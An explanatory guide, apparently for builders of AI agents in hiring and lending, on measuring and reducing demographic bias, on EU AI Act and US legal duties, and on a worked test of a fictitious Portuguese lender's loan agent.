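The design made it easy to follow the AI's advice, because all four qualified applicants were equally good and reviewers lost nothing by agreeing. The simulated AI also never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the experiment does not show whether reviewers would overrule a plainly wrong recommendation. It does show that they are unlikely to correct a bias between similar applicants, where a name matters most. A reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time also has little chance of noticing a pattern across hundreds.

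Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before reviewing the résumés. This raised the selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Reviewers could also make their own shortlist before seeing the agent's. People chose evenly without advice, which suggests that this could help, but the experiment did not test it.

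### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the builder needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-bias instruction | Control of the prompt | Worked with short prompts, but failed with company details and in the Japanese study |
| Request for an explanation | Control of the prompt | Mixed results, and sometimes larger gaps |
| Hiding names | Control of the agent's input | Removes bias that depends on the name alone; other details still reveal the group |
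| Tagging memories | Control of the agent's memory | Cut the growth of bias by more than half in one simulation |
| Activation editing | The model's weights | Kept gaps below 2.5 points in four open models, for race and gender only |
| Human review | Trained staff with enough time | Reviewers largely reproduced biased advice in one experiment |

Activation editing has the strongest results, but they come from one study of models that are now old. For a builder with a closed model, hiding names is the most useful first step, since it takes little effort and removes a cue that few decisions need. The builder should then use matched applications to test the remaining details, such as languages, colleges and dates. An anti-bias instruction does no obvious harm, but a builder should rely on it only if it closes the gap between groups when tested in the agent's full prompt. Human reviewers are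 still needed for unusual cases and appeals, but bias between similar applicants is easier to find by comparing the groups' selection rates in both the agent's recommendations and the reviewers' final decisions.

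## What the law requires of builders

In the European Union, many builders will soon have a legal duty to look for such bias. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring for loans as examples. The act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, also includes emergency patient triage. The United States has no comparable federal statute, so builders there mainly face discrimination lawsuits and a few state and city rules.

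Under the AI Act, the "provider" is the organisation that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, and the "deployer" is an organisation that uses it at work. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) classes a firm that builds a foundation model into an HR screening system as the system's provider, even though another company trained the model. A builder is therefore normally a provider, and a bank that builds a lending agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

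Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take an agent out of the high-risk category, because human involvement does not change what the system is for, the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The Commission released the draft on 19 May 2026, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

### When the European duties start

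The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

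| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force, with wider permission to use sensitive data in bias tests |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for Annex III uses, including hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in products under EU safety law, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

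A hiring agent that is already on the market in December 2027 stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the foundation model counts as such a change. Since two models can produce quite different results for the same applicants, a builder who replaces the model may lose the exemption.

### What Article 10 demands of data

Article 10 covers training data, validation data (which developers use to adjust a system) and testing data. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, these must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will deal with, and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of its use. For an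 agent that handles loans to Portuguese cafés, American loan files would fit the geographical setting poorly, and files from large Portuguese companies would fit the context poorly.

The provider must also manage the data, which includes tracking their origin, preparation and labelling, stating what they are supposed to measure, and identifying gaps. It must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 10 sets no maximum gap in selection rates and names no test. Examining the data will not show whether an agent is fair, because models with identical training data, such as the ten Pythia models, can differ in bias.

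### Whose data Article 10 covers

Article 10 does not specify how it applies to a builder who did not train the model. On the broadest reading, it covers the model developer's training corpus. Article 10(1) applies the criteria to high-risk systems that involve model training, and does not limit the criteria to data the provider handled. According to the European Commission's non-binding summary, the requirements apply to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems".

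Few builders could comply with that reading. The developers of the leading models do not disclose what their corpora contain, and no web corpus is representative of one country's borrowers. Article 10(3) allows a combination of datasets to meet the criteria, so a builder might argue that its own local data make up for gaps in the corpus, but it would have to know what those gaps were.

Another reading limits the builder's duty to data it controls, such as its fine-tuning examples and test cases. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns the act's requirements into 43 automated checks, argues that an organisation using someone else's model does not ordinarily control the training corpus or have to document it. Even if the organisation becomes a provider by fine-tuning the model, it can largely rely on the developer's documents for the original version.

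Teichmann describes a similar division of labour for foundation models, in which a company that fine-tunes a model documents its own changes and relies on the original documentation for the rest. That principle comes from a recital about general-purpose models, so it supports this reading of Article 10 only by analogy.

A builder who only writes instructions for a finished model might claim an even lighter duty. Article 10(6) applies the criteria only to testing data when a system is developed without techniques that involve training models. The builder has not trained a model, but the agent still depends on a trained one, and lawmakers may have meant this exemption for software that follows hand-written rules. If the exemption covers prompted models, a builder would probably lose it by fine-tuning one on past decisions.

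The draft guidelines of May 2026 explain which systems are high-risk but don't address whose data Article 10 covers. The act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 25, and these could settle that question. For now, the reading based on control is the most workable, because it gives each duty to the organisation that can carry it out. Article 10 covers the builder's testing data under all three readings, so a builder can safely start with a test set that comes from the right country and includes enough people from each group.

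*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies a gap that remains on any of these readings. Article 10 suits a finite dataset that exists before deployment, whereas an agent may keep collecting data. The paper makes this point about personal data, but the point also applies to the memories an agent stores. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, a user's prejudiced anecdotes affected an agent's later salary estimates, and a check before deployment could not have found those anecdotes because the user had not yet told them. The act requires providers to manage risks continuously, but *Regulating AI Agents* argues this is not enough without continuous data governance.

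### What a builder can obtain from suppliers

Even if the builder does not have to document the corpus, it needs information from the developer to judge the model. Besides the Annex XII documentation, it can use Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the act. The amended text appears in the European Commission's *Article 25*.

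The Omnibus added the words "AI model" to this paragraph, so it now clearly covers foundation models. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools and components does not apply to general-purpose models. The duty therefore extends to models that anyone can download, though the act does not specify how their developers should make agreements with every builder who downloads one.

A builder who turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general office assistant to screen job applicants, becomes the new provider. Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the builder targeted access for testing, unless that provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A builder should check for such a clause before starting work.

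Article 25(4) has no such opt-out, but the parties still have to agree on what information is necessary, and a small lender has little leverage over a large developer. Trade secrets may also cause disputes. Article 25(5) expressly protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, so it is unclear how much a developer can withhold from the written agreement.

The Omnibus made these duties easier to enforce. Breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. A builder without a proper agreement could be fined as well as the developer. The EU's AI Office may also publish voluntary contract terms. A builder negotiating its own terms should ask for specific evidence, such as selection rates by age for the exact model version it will use, because a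 developer could fulfil a promise of "information on bias" with only general assurances.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

A builder has to know applicants' ethnicity or disability status to compare selection rates between groups. EU data-protection law treats this information as a special category and forbids its use, with some exceptions. Marvin van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) describes the problem as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data-protection law.

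Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can therefore use this data to test an agent it has bought, and a developer can use it to test its foundation model. One stated reason for the extension is that deployers' own actions can cause bias. For example, an employer might introduce bias by adding a description of its culture to the prompt, as in the experiment by Karvonen and Marks.

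Using the data must be "strictly necessary", a higher standard than the Commission had proposed, as Cuatrecasas notes. Article 4a also sets these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with strong security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
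- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

A builder can run a matched-application test without this permission, because the test uses invented people. To rely on the permission, the builder would therefore have to explain why that test was not enough. One possible reason is that a matched test cannot show how the agent's use of credit history affects real groups of borrowers.

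The ban on access by other parties may prevent a builder from sending applicants' ethnicity to a model on the developer's servers. Keeping that information separate and combining it with the agent's decisions afterwards is safer. Age and gender are not special categories, so a builder can compare selection rates by either under the ordinary data-protection rules.

Article 10 will require builders of high-risk agents to look for bias. Article 4a does not require anyone to do so, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, but it already applies, so these builders can begin testing before December 2027.

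Once the high-risk duties apply, deployers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which will give them a record of decisions to analyse. The results may not stay private, because the amended Article 77 lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law request documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems.

### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI even where the statutes do not mention AI. The main test of a software supplier's liability is a proposed class action that Derek Mobley brought in 2023 against Workday, whose HR software many employers use to screen applicants. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI tools discriminate against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people.

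The plaintiffs had applied for jobs at other companies, so they needed a legal basis for holding Workday responsible. Federal employment statutes cover employers and their agents. The plaintiffs argue that Workday became the employers' agent when employers handed the task of rejecting applicants to its software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed this theory to proceed but rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. The plaintiffs do not have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate, because they can rely on disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral.

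On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin mostly refused Workday's request to dismiss recent additions to the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside California because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. She also kept a claim that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

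These rulings let the case continue but do not establish that Workday discriminated. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools make no hiring decisions and consider only job qualifications. Claims Journal does not report whether the tools use foundation models, and the agent theory does not depend on whether they do.

The builder of a hiring agent could face the same argument if employers let the agent reject applicants. Limiting the agent to qualifications might not be enough of a defence, because a gap in employment can reflect illness, and the résumés in the Singapore study revealed ethnicity and gender even without names. The foundation model's developer is less exposed to this argument, since employers give the screening task to the builder.

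### New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each by the rate of the most-selected group. The combinations can reveal gaps such as the penalty for Black men in An and colleagues' résumé test.

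The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, this count can miss a gap among the highest scorers. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability.

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, covers those traits and applies to lending and health care as well as hiring. The maker of a high-risk system must describe the type of training data, the known limits and the tests for discrimination, and most organisations that use the system must assess its effects every year. The legislature later postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. A builder should check for further amendments before relying on the 2024 text.

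## Judging and recording whether a model fits a use

Official guidance recommends testing a model before relying on it, but builders have to work out most of the method themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), from the American standards agency NIST, is a companion to the agency's general framework of 2023. It suggests voluntary actions such as reviewing model cards and setting minimum standards for deployment. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, deals specifically with agents. Neither document presents its advice as a sequence of steps for choosing a model, or explains how to measure a knowledge cutoff or how many cases a bias test needs.

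The nine steps below combine this guidance with the research on bias, cutoffs and domain gaps. Their order and the last column are a synthesis, not an official standard.

| Step | Official guidance | Added by the synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision and the people it affects | Risk factors, context of use, standards set in advance | Separate counts of each possible recommendation |
| 2. List what the model must know | Advice to document knowledge limits | Separate treatment of facts that can change |
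| 3. Read the disclosures | Review of model cards and training data | A test for each important unknown |
| 4. Measure the cutoff | No method | The whole step |
| 5. Test a stratified sample of cases | Tests on realistic, varied cases | Enough cases from rare groups; runs with and without documents |
| 6. Run matched applications | Tests that change one detail of a prompt | Sample sizes and detection floors |
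| 7. Apply remedies | Retrieval, filters, limits on the agent | A choice of remedy based on the test results |
| 8. Retest the whole agent | Repeated tests of the full workflow | New matched tests of the clues that remain |
| 9. Accept, restrict or reject | A judgment about the remaining risk | Limits that apply to the margin of error as well |

The following example uses a fictitious lender, model and test results to show how the steps work. A Portuguese lender receives 6,000 small-business loan applications a year and wants an agent that recommends approving each one, declining it or referring it to a specialist.

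### The decision and the people it affects

IMDA advises organisations to consider how likely an agent is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. It also notes that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better than an agent does. The risk depends partly on how much error the task can tolerate, whether someone can reverse the agent's actions, and how much an outside supplier discloses.

One of IMDA's case studies describes how the software company Dayos sorts its IT requests. Dayos asks how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the 60% of requests that are low-risk, such as password resets, and needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30%. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

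By these criteria, a loan needs at least a person's approval. A lender cannot easily recover money it has paid out, and a business that it wrongly refuses may close before an appeal. The invented lender therefore has a loan officer make every final decision. The Singaporean bank OCBC set a similar limit for agents that draft memos on the sources of private-banking clients' wealth. Staff check the memos, and the agents make no credit decisions.

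The lender needs to count all three recommendations for each group. Suppose the agent recommends approving 56% of both older and younger owners, but declining 24% of older owners and 14% of younger ones. The approval rates would be equal, although a larger share of older owners would face a refusal.

Before testing, the lender sets two limits. The agent must make the correct recommendation in at least 85% of cases of each type. Any gap between groups, including its margin of error, must also be within two percentage points in either direction. The lender chooses these numbers itself, but setting them first prevents it from relaxing them after seeing the results.

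Two experienced loan officers independently decide the correct recommendation for each test file, then settle any disagreements. Past decisions would make a worse answer key because they may reflect the lender's old biases. Repayment records exist only for loans the lender granted, so they cannot show which refusals were mistakes.

### What the model must know

The lender then lists the knowledge its decisions require. Interest rates, tax rules and the limits of public guarantee schemes can change, so ordinary software will look them up for every case. The model has to read Portuguese accounts and recognise, for example, that a beach café may have almost no income in winter.

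Looking up documents helps only if they are current. In another of IMDA's case studies, Cyber Sierra's agent for filling in security questionnaires gave wrong answers when its document collection contained expired versions. Cyber Sierra labelled the documents with versions and expiry dates so that software, rather than the agent, could select the current ones.

The lender next reads the model cards and data summaries of several candidate models. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, analysed 20 model cards and datasheets containing more than 1,200 sentences. They found much information that a builder could turn into requirements, but also repetition and uneven detail. They looked for good examples, so a typical card may be less useful.

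Each important statement should lead to a requirement, a test or an entry in a list of unknowns. If a card lists an earlier cutoff for some domains, the lender has to test the model on lending rules separately. If the card describes the model as multilingual without giving the share of Portuguese in the training data, the lender records the share as unknown and tests the model on Portuguese files. If a supplier discloses too little, IMDA suggests looking for an alternative or narrowing the agent's task.

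Public leaderboards can help to shortlist models, but not to choose between models with similar scores. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, reanalysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the differences between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### What an old cutoff costs

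To measure the cutoff, the lender writes 20 questions about each month's changes to lending and tax rules. The score for a single month can be off by about 20 percentage points, so the lender looks for a pattern over several months. The chosen model has a stated cutoff of March 2026. Its accuracy starts to fall in October 2025 and is lowest in May 2026.

The lender then reads 200 recent files and finds 24, or 12%, in which the right recommendation depends on a rule that has changed since October 2025. The error these cases add to the agent's overall error rate is

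added error = share of cases × (1 − accuracy on those cases)

| Source of the rule | Accuracy on these cases | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | 0.2 | 0.12 × 0.8 = 9.6 percentage points |
| Retrieval | 0.8 | 0.12 × 0.2 = 2.4 percentage points |

Retrieval would therefore prevent about seven wrong recommendations per 100 applications. The accuracies are invented but roughly match those in the German-law test by Prior and colleagues.

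The 12% comes from 200 files, so the true share could be between about 7.5% and 16.5%. The loss from relying on memory would then be between 6 and 13 points. The errors may also fall mainly on one group. If the changed rule concerns guarantees for new businesses, most of them will affect people starting their first company.

### Which cases the model handles badly

A random sample would contain few unusual businesses, so the lender tests 100 files of each main type. It runs every file twice, once with the relevant documents and once without them.

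| Type of file | Share of applications | Correct without documents | Correct with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 95% | 96% |
| Seasonal business | 12% | 74% | 94% |
| Owner with a foreign credit history | 8% | 77% | 79% |

With documents, the agent would be right on 94.4% of all applications, but that average includes weaker results on foreign credit histories. A guide to seasonal accounts solves the problem with seasonal businesses. Documents barely help with foreign credit histories, so those errors probably come from the model's reasoning or its command of the languages in the records.

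NIST recommends using benchmark results when selecting a model, but warns that a model that does well on professional licensing exams may not be reliable in the profession. The lender would not have learned of either weakness from a high score on a finance exam.

### How many matched applications to run

The number of cases a bias test needs depends on the smallest gap it has to detect. For two separate groups of applications, the usual approximation is

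n per group ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the approval rate and d is the gap, written as a proportion. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size d. In the lending test by Vohra and Ravikiran, the models approved 56% of applications. With p = 0.56, detecting a five-point gap takes 2 × 7.84 × 0.2464 / 0.05², or about 1,545 applications per group. A two-point gap takes about 9,660.

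Matched applications can need far fewer. The two versions of a file have the same income, debts and accounts, so most pairs receive the same decision. If q is the share of pairs with different decisions, then

number of pairs ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² q / d²

If the decisions on the two versions were unrelated, q would be 2p(1 − p), or about 49%, and the lender would still need 9,660 pairs to detect a two-point gap. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses this expression as the upper limit for q and the gap itself as the lower limit. The lender needs only 1,960 pairs if 10% of them receive different decisions, and about 1,180 if 6% do. In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different decisions in 5.8% of pairs.

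*TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, describes McNemar's test, the standard method for comparing paired decisions. The test uses only the pairs in which the decisions differ, and measures whether they favour one side more often than chance would explain.

These numbers assume that every pair comes from a different file. If the lender made 2,000 pairs by putting 20 sets of names on 100 files, results from the same file would tend to be correlated, and the test would be less precise than it seemed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for related cases like these. The problem may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a reported standard error is half its true size, the test needs four times as many cases to be as precise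 as its designers believe.

Running each case several times also helps when the model's answers vary. In a 198-question example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The paper advises against turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier results. The lender should test at the temperature its agent will use.

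For its age test, the lender makes two versions of each of 2,000 past files that differ only in the owner's date of birth. The agent approves only the younger version in 118 pairs and only the older version in 82. The gap is 36/2,000, or 1.8 percentage points against older owners, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.2 points. The agent fails the test because the upper end of that interval exceeds the lender's limit.

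The lender should run this test on at least two candidate models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* calls the choice of model "itself a substantive equity decision" because its audit found two opposite racial biases. Inclusive wording in a job advertisement could favor non-White candidates, while wording about cultural fit could disadvantage them, so a remedy for one bias could make the other worse.

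### Remedies and a second test

The lending policy does not use the owner's age, so the lender has software remove dates of birth before the agent receives a file. The two versions in the first test would now be identical, so the lender instead varies the remaining clues to age, such as the dates of qualifications and first names typical of different generations. The agent approves only the younger version in 62 pairs and only the older version in 58. The gap falls to 0.2 points, with a margin of error from −0.9 to 1.3, and is now within the limit.

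The second test has to cover the whole agent, including its instructions, documents and tools. NIST recommends reassessing a model after a builder fine-tunes it or adds retrieval. IMDA recommends checking whether an agent follows its procedures, calls the right tools and sends cases to a person when it should. It also advises running the same cases repeatedly and with small changes, because an agent may behave differently each time.

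The way an agent returns its decision also needs testing. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit hiring decisions through a software function instead of as text, they found no significant racial gap. But the margin of error ran from −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points, which is too wide to show a lender with a two-point limit that the gap falls within it.

A lender's assessment should also cover the loan officers who review the agent's recommendations. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. If an officer approves every recommendation within seconds, the lender should not count that as human review.

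### Accept, restrict or reject

The invented agent meets the accuracy limit for standard and seasonal files but not for foreign credit histories. The lender accepts it on the condition that software sends every file with a foreign credit history straight to a specialist. This avoids the agent's mistakes on those files, but foreign-born owners could wait longer for an answer, so the lender has to track waiting times as well as decisions.

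If foreign credit histories made up half of all applications, another model would probably be a better choice. The lender should reject the model if the age gap remains too large after the lender has tried every available remedy. It should also reject a model that the developer can change without notice, because the test results might no longer apply to the version in use.

IMDA points out that some risk always remains and that the organisation has to decide whether it is tolerable. It also recommends introducing the agent gradually. The lender could start with one branch and have officers write down their own recommendation before they see the agent's.

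### The builder's record

NIST suggests that an organisation's inventory of AI systems should list the underlying model, its version and how the organisation accesses it, along with known problems and the people responsible for oversight. It also recommends documenting risks that the organisation cannot measure, and explaining why. The lender's finished record might look like this:

| Entry | Invented loan agent |
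|---|---|
| Model | Model B, version of 1 September 2026, used through the developer's service |
| Use | Recommendations on business loans of up to €50,000; a loan officer decides |
| Unknowns about the training data | Share of Portuguese text; coverage of Portuguese lending rules; how the data portray older and foreign-born owners; overlap with public tests |
| Cutoff | Stated: March 2026. Measured: accuracy falls from October 2025 and is lowest from May 2026 |
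| Cost of changed rules | 9.6 points of error from memory, 2.4 with retrieval |
| Weak domains | Foreign credit histories; seasonal businesses if the accounting guide is missing |
| Age gap in approvals | 0.2 points against older owners (−0.9 to 1.3); detection floor 1.5 |
| Gender gap in approvals | 0.6 points in favour of women (−0.5 to 1.7); detection floor 1.5 |
| Gap between Portuguese and Ukrainian names in approvals | 0.3 points in favour of Portuguese names (−0.8 to 1.4); detection floor 1.5 |
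| Age gap in declines | 0.3 points against older owners (−0.6 to 1.2); detection floor 1.3 |
| Not measured | Disability, because the lender has not found realistic clues to vary; gaps among real applicants, until enough have applied |
| Excluded uses | Foreign credit histories, consumer loans, larger loans and final decisions |
| Events that force a retest | New model version; change to instructions, documents or tools; new type of customer; change in the law; unexpected shift in recommendations or overrides |
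| Responsible person | Head of small-business lending |

The detection floors matter as much as the gaps, because a later reader can see from them that the tests could have missed a one-point gap but would probably have detected a two-point gap.

The retest events follow IMDA's advice to review an agent after changes to its technology, its setting, its performance or the regulations. IMDA allows a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt. That may be too lenient for bias, since Karvonen and Marks found that adding company details to a hiring prompt widened the racial gaps they measured. The lender should rerun at least the matched applications whenever it changes the agent's instructions.

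After a model update, the lender can run the old and new versions on the same files and compare the decisions pair by pair. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also compares two samples from the same model, to show how much difference arises by chance. The lender can run the old version only while it is still available, so the lender should save the answers from every test.

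Monitoring real applicants is necessary but slow. If a tenth of the lender's 6,000 yearly applicants are over 60, a year of decisions would let the lender reliably detect only approval gaps of about six percentage points or more. Smaller gaps could continue for years before the lender had enough cases to confirm them.

### Can outcome tests replace knowledge of the training data?

The lender bases its decision almost entirely on test results. Asking what the model learned from is largely pointless for judging demographic bias, because models with identical training data can differ in bias. The lender found its agent's gap of 1.8 points by testing it on 2,000 pairs of applications, and no disclosure would have revealed it.

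The objection is weaker for gaps in knowledge, because a test can find weaknesses only in the kinds of cases it includes. The lender tested seasonal businesses because it already knew they were unusual. It could not prepare 100 files for every trade in Portugal. If the corpus were open, a search might show that it contained almost nothing about a group such as farming cooperatives, and the lender could add them to the test before one applied for a loan.

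Information about the training data also helps a builder interpret a good score. A model may do much worse on new cases if its training data included the test questions or revealed which borrowers' employers later failed. NIST advises builders to document any possible overlap between a benchmark and the training data. A lender that cannot find out whether they overlap can reduce the problem by testing the model on private files whose outcomes became known after its measured training cutoff, but such files may be scarce.

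Test results also apply only to the conditions tested. NIST notes that current tests may not match the conditions of actual use, and lists poor visibility into training data among the reasons risks are hard to estimate.

A builder who had to choose between outcome tests and training-data disclosures should choose the tests. Disclosures take only a few hours to read and can rule out an unsuitable model early, but the leading developers' summaries are too vague to justify accepting a model. If two models do equally well in the tests, the builder should prefer the one with better-documented data, because it will be easier to work out which cases to add to the next test.
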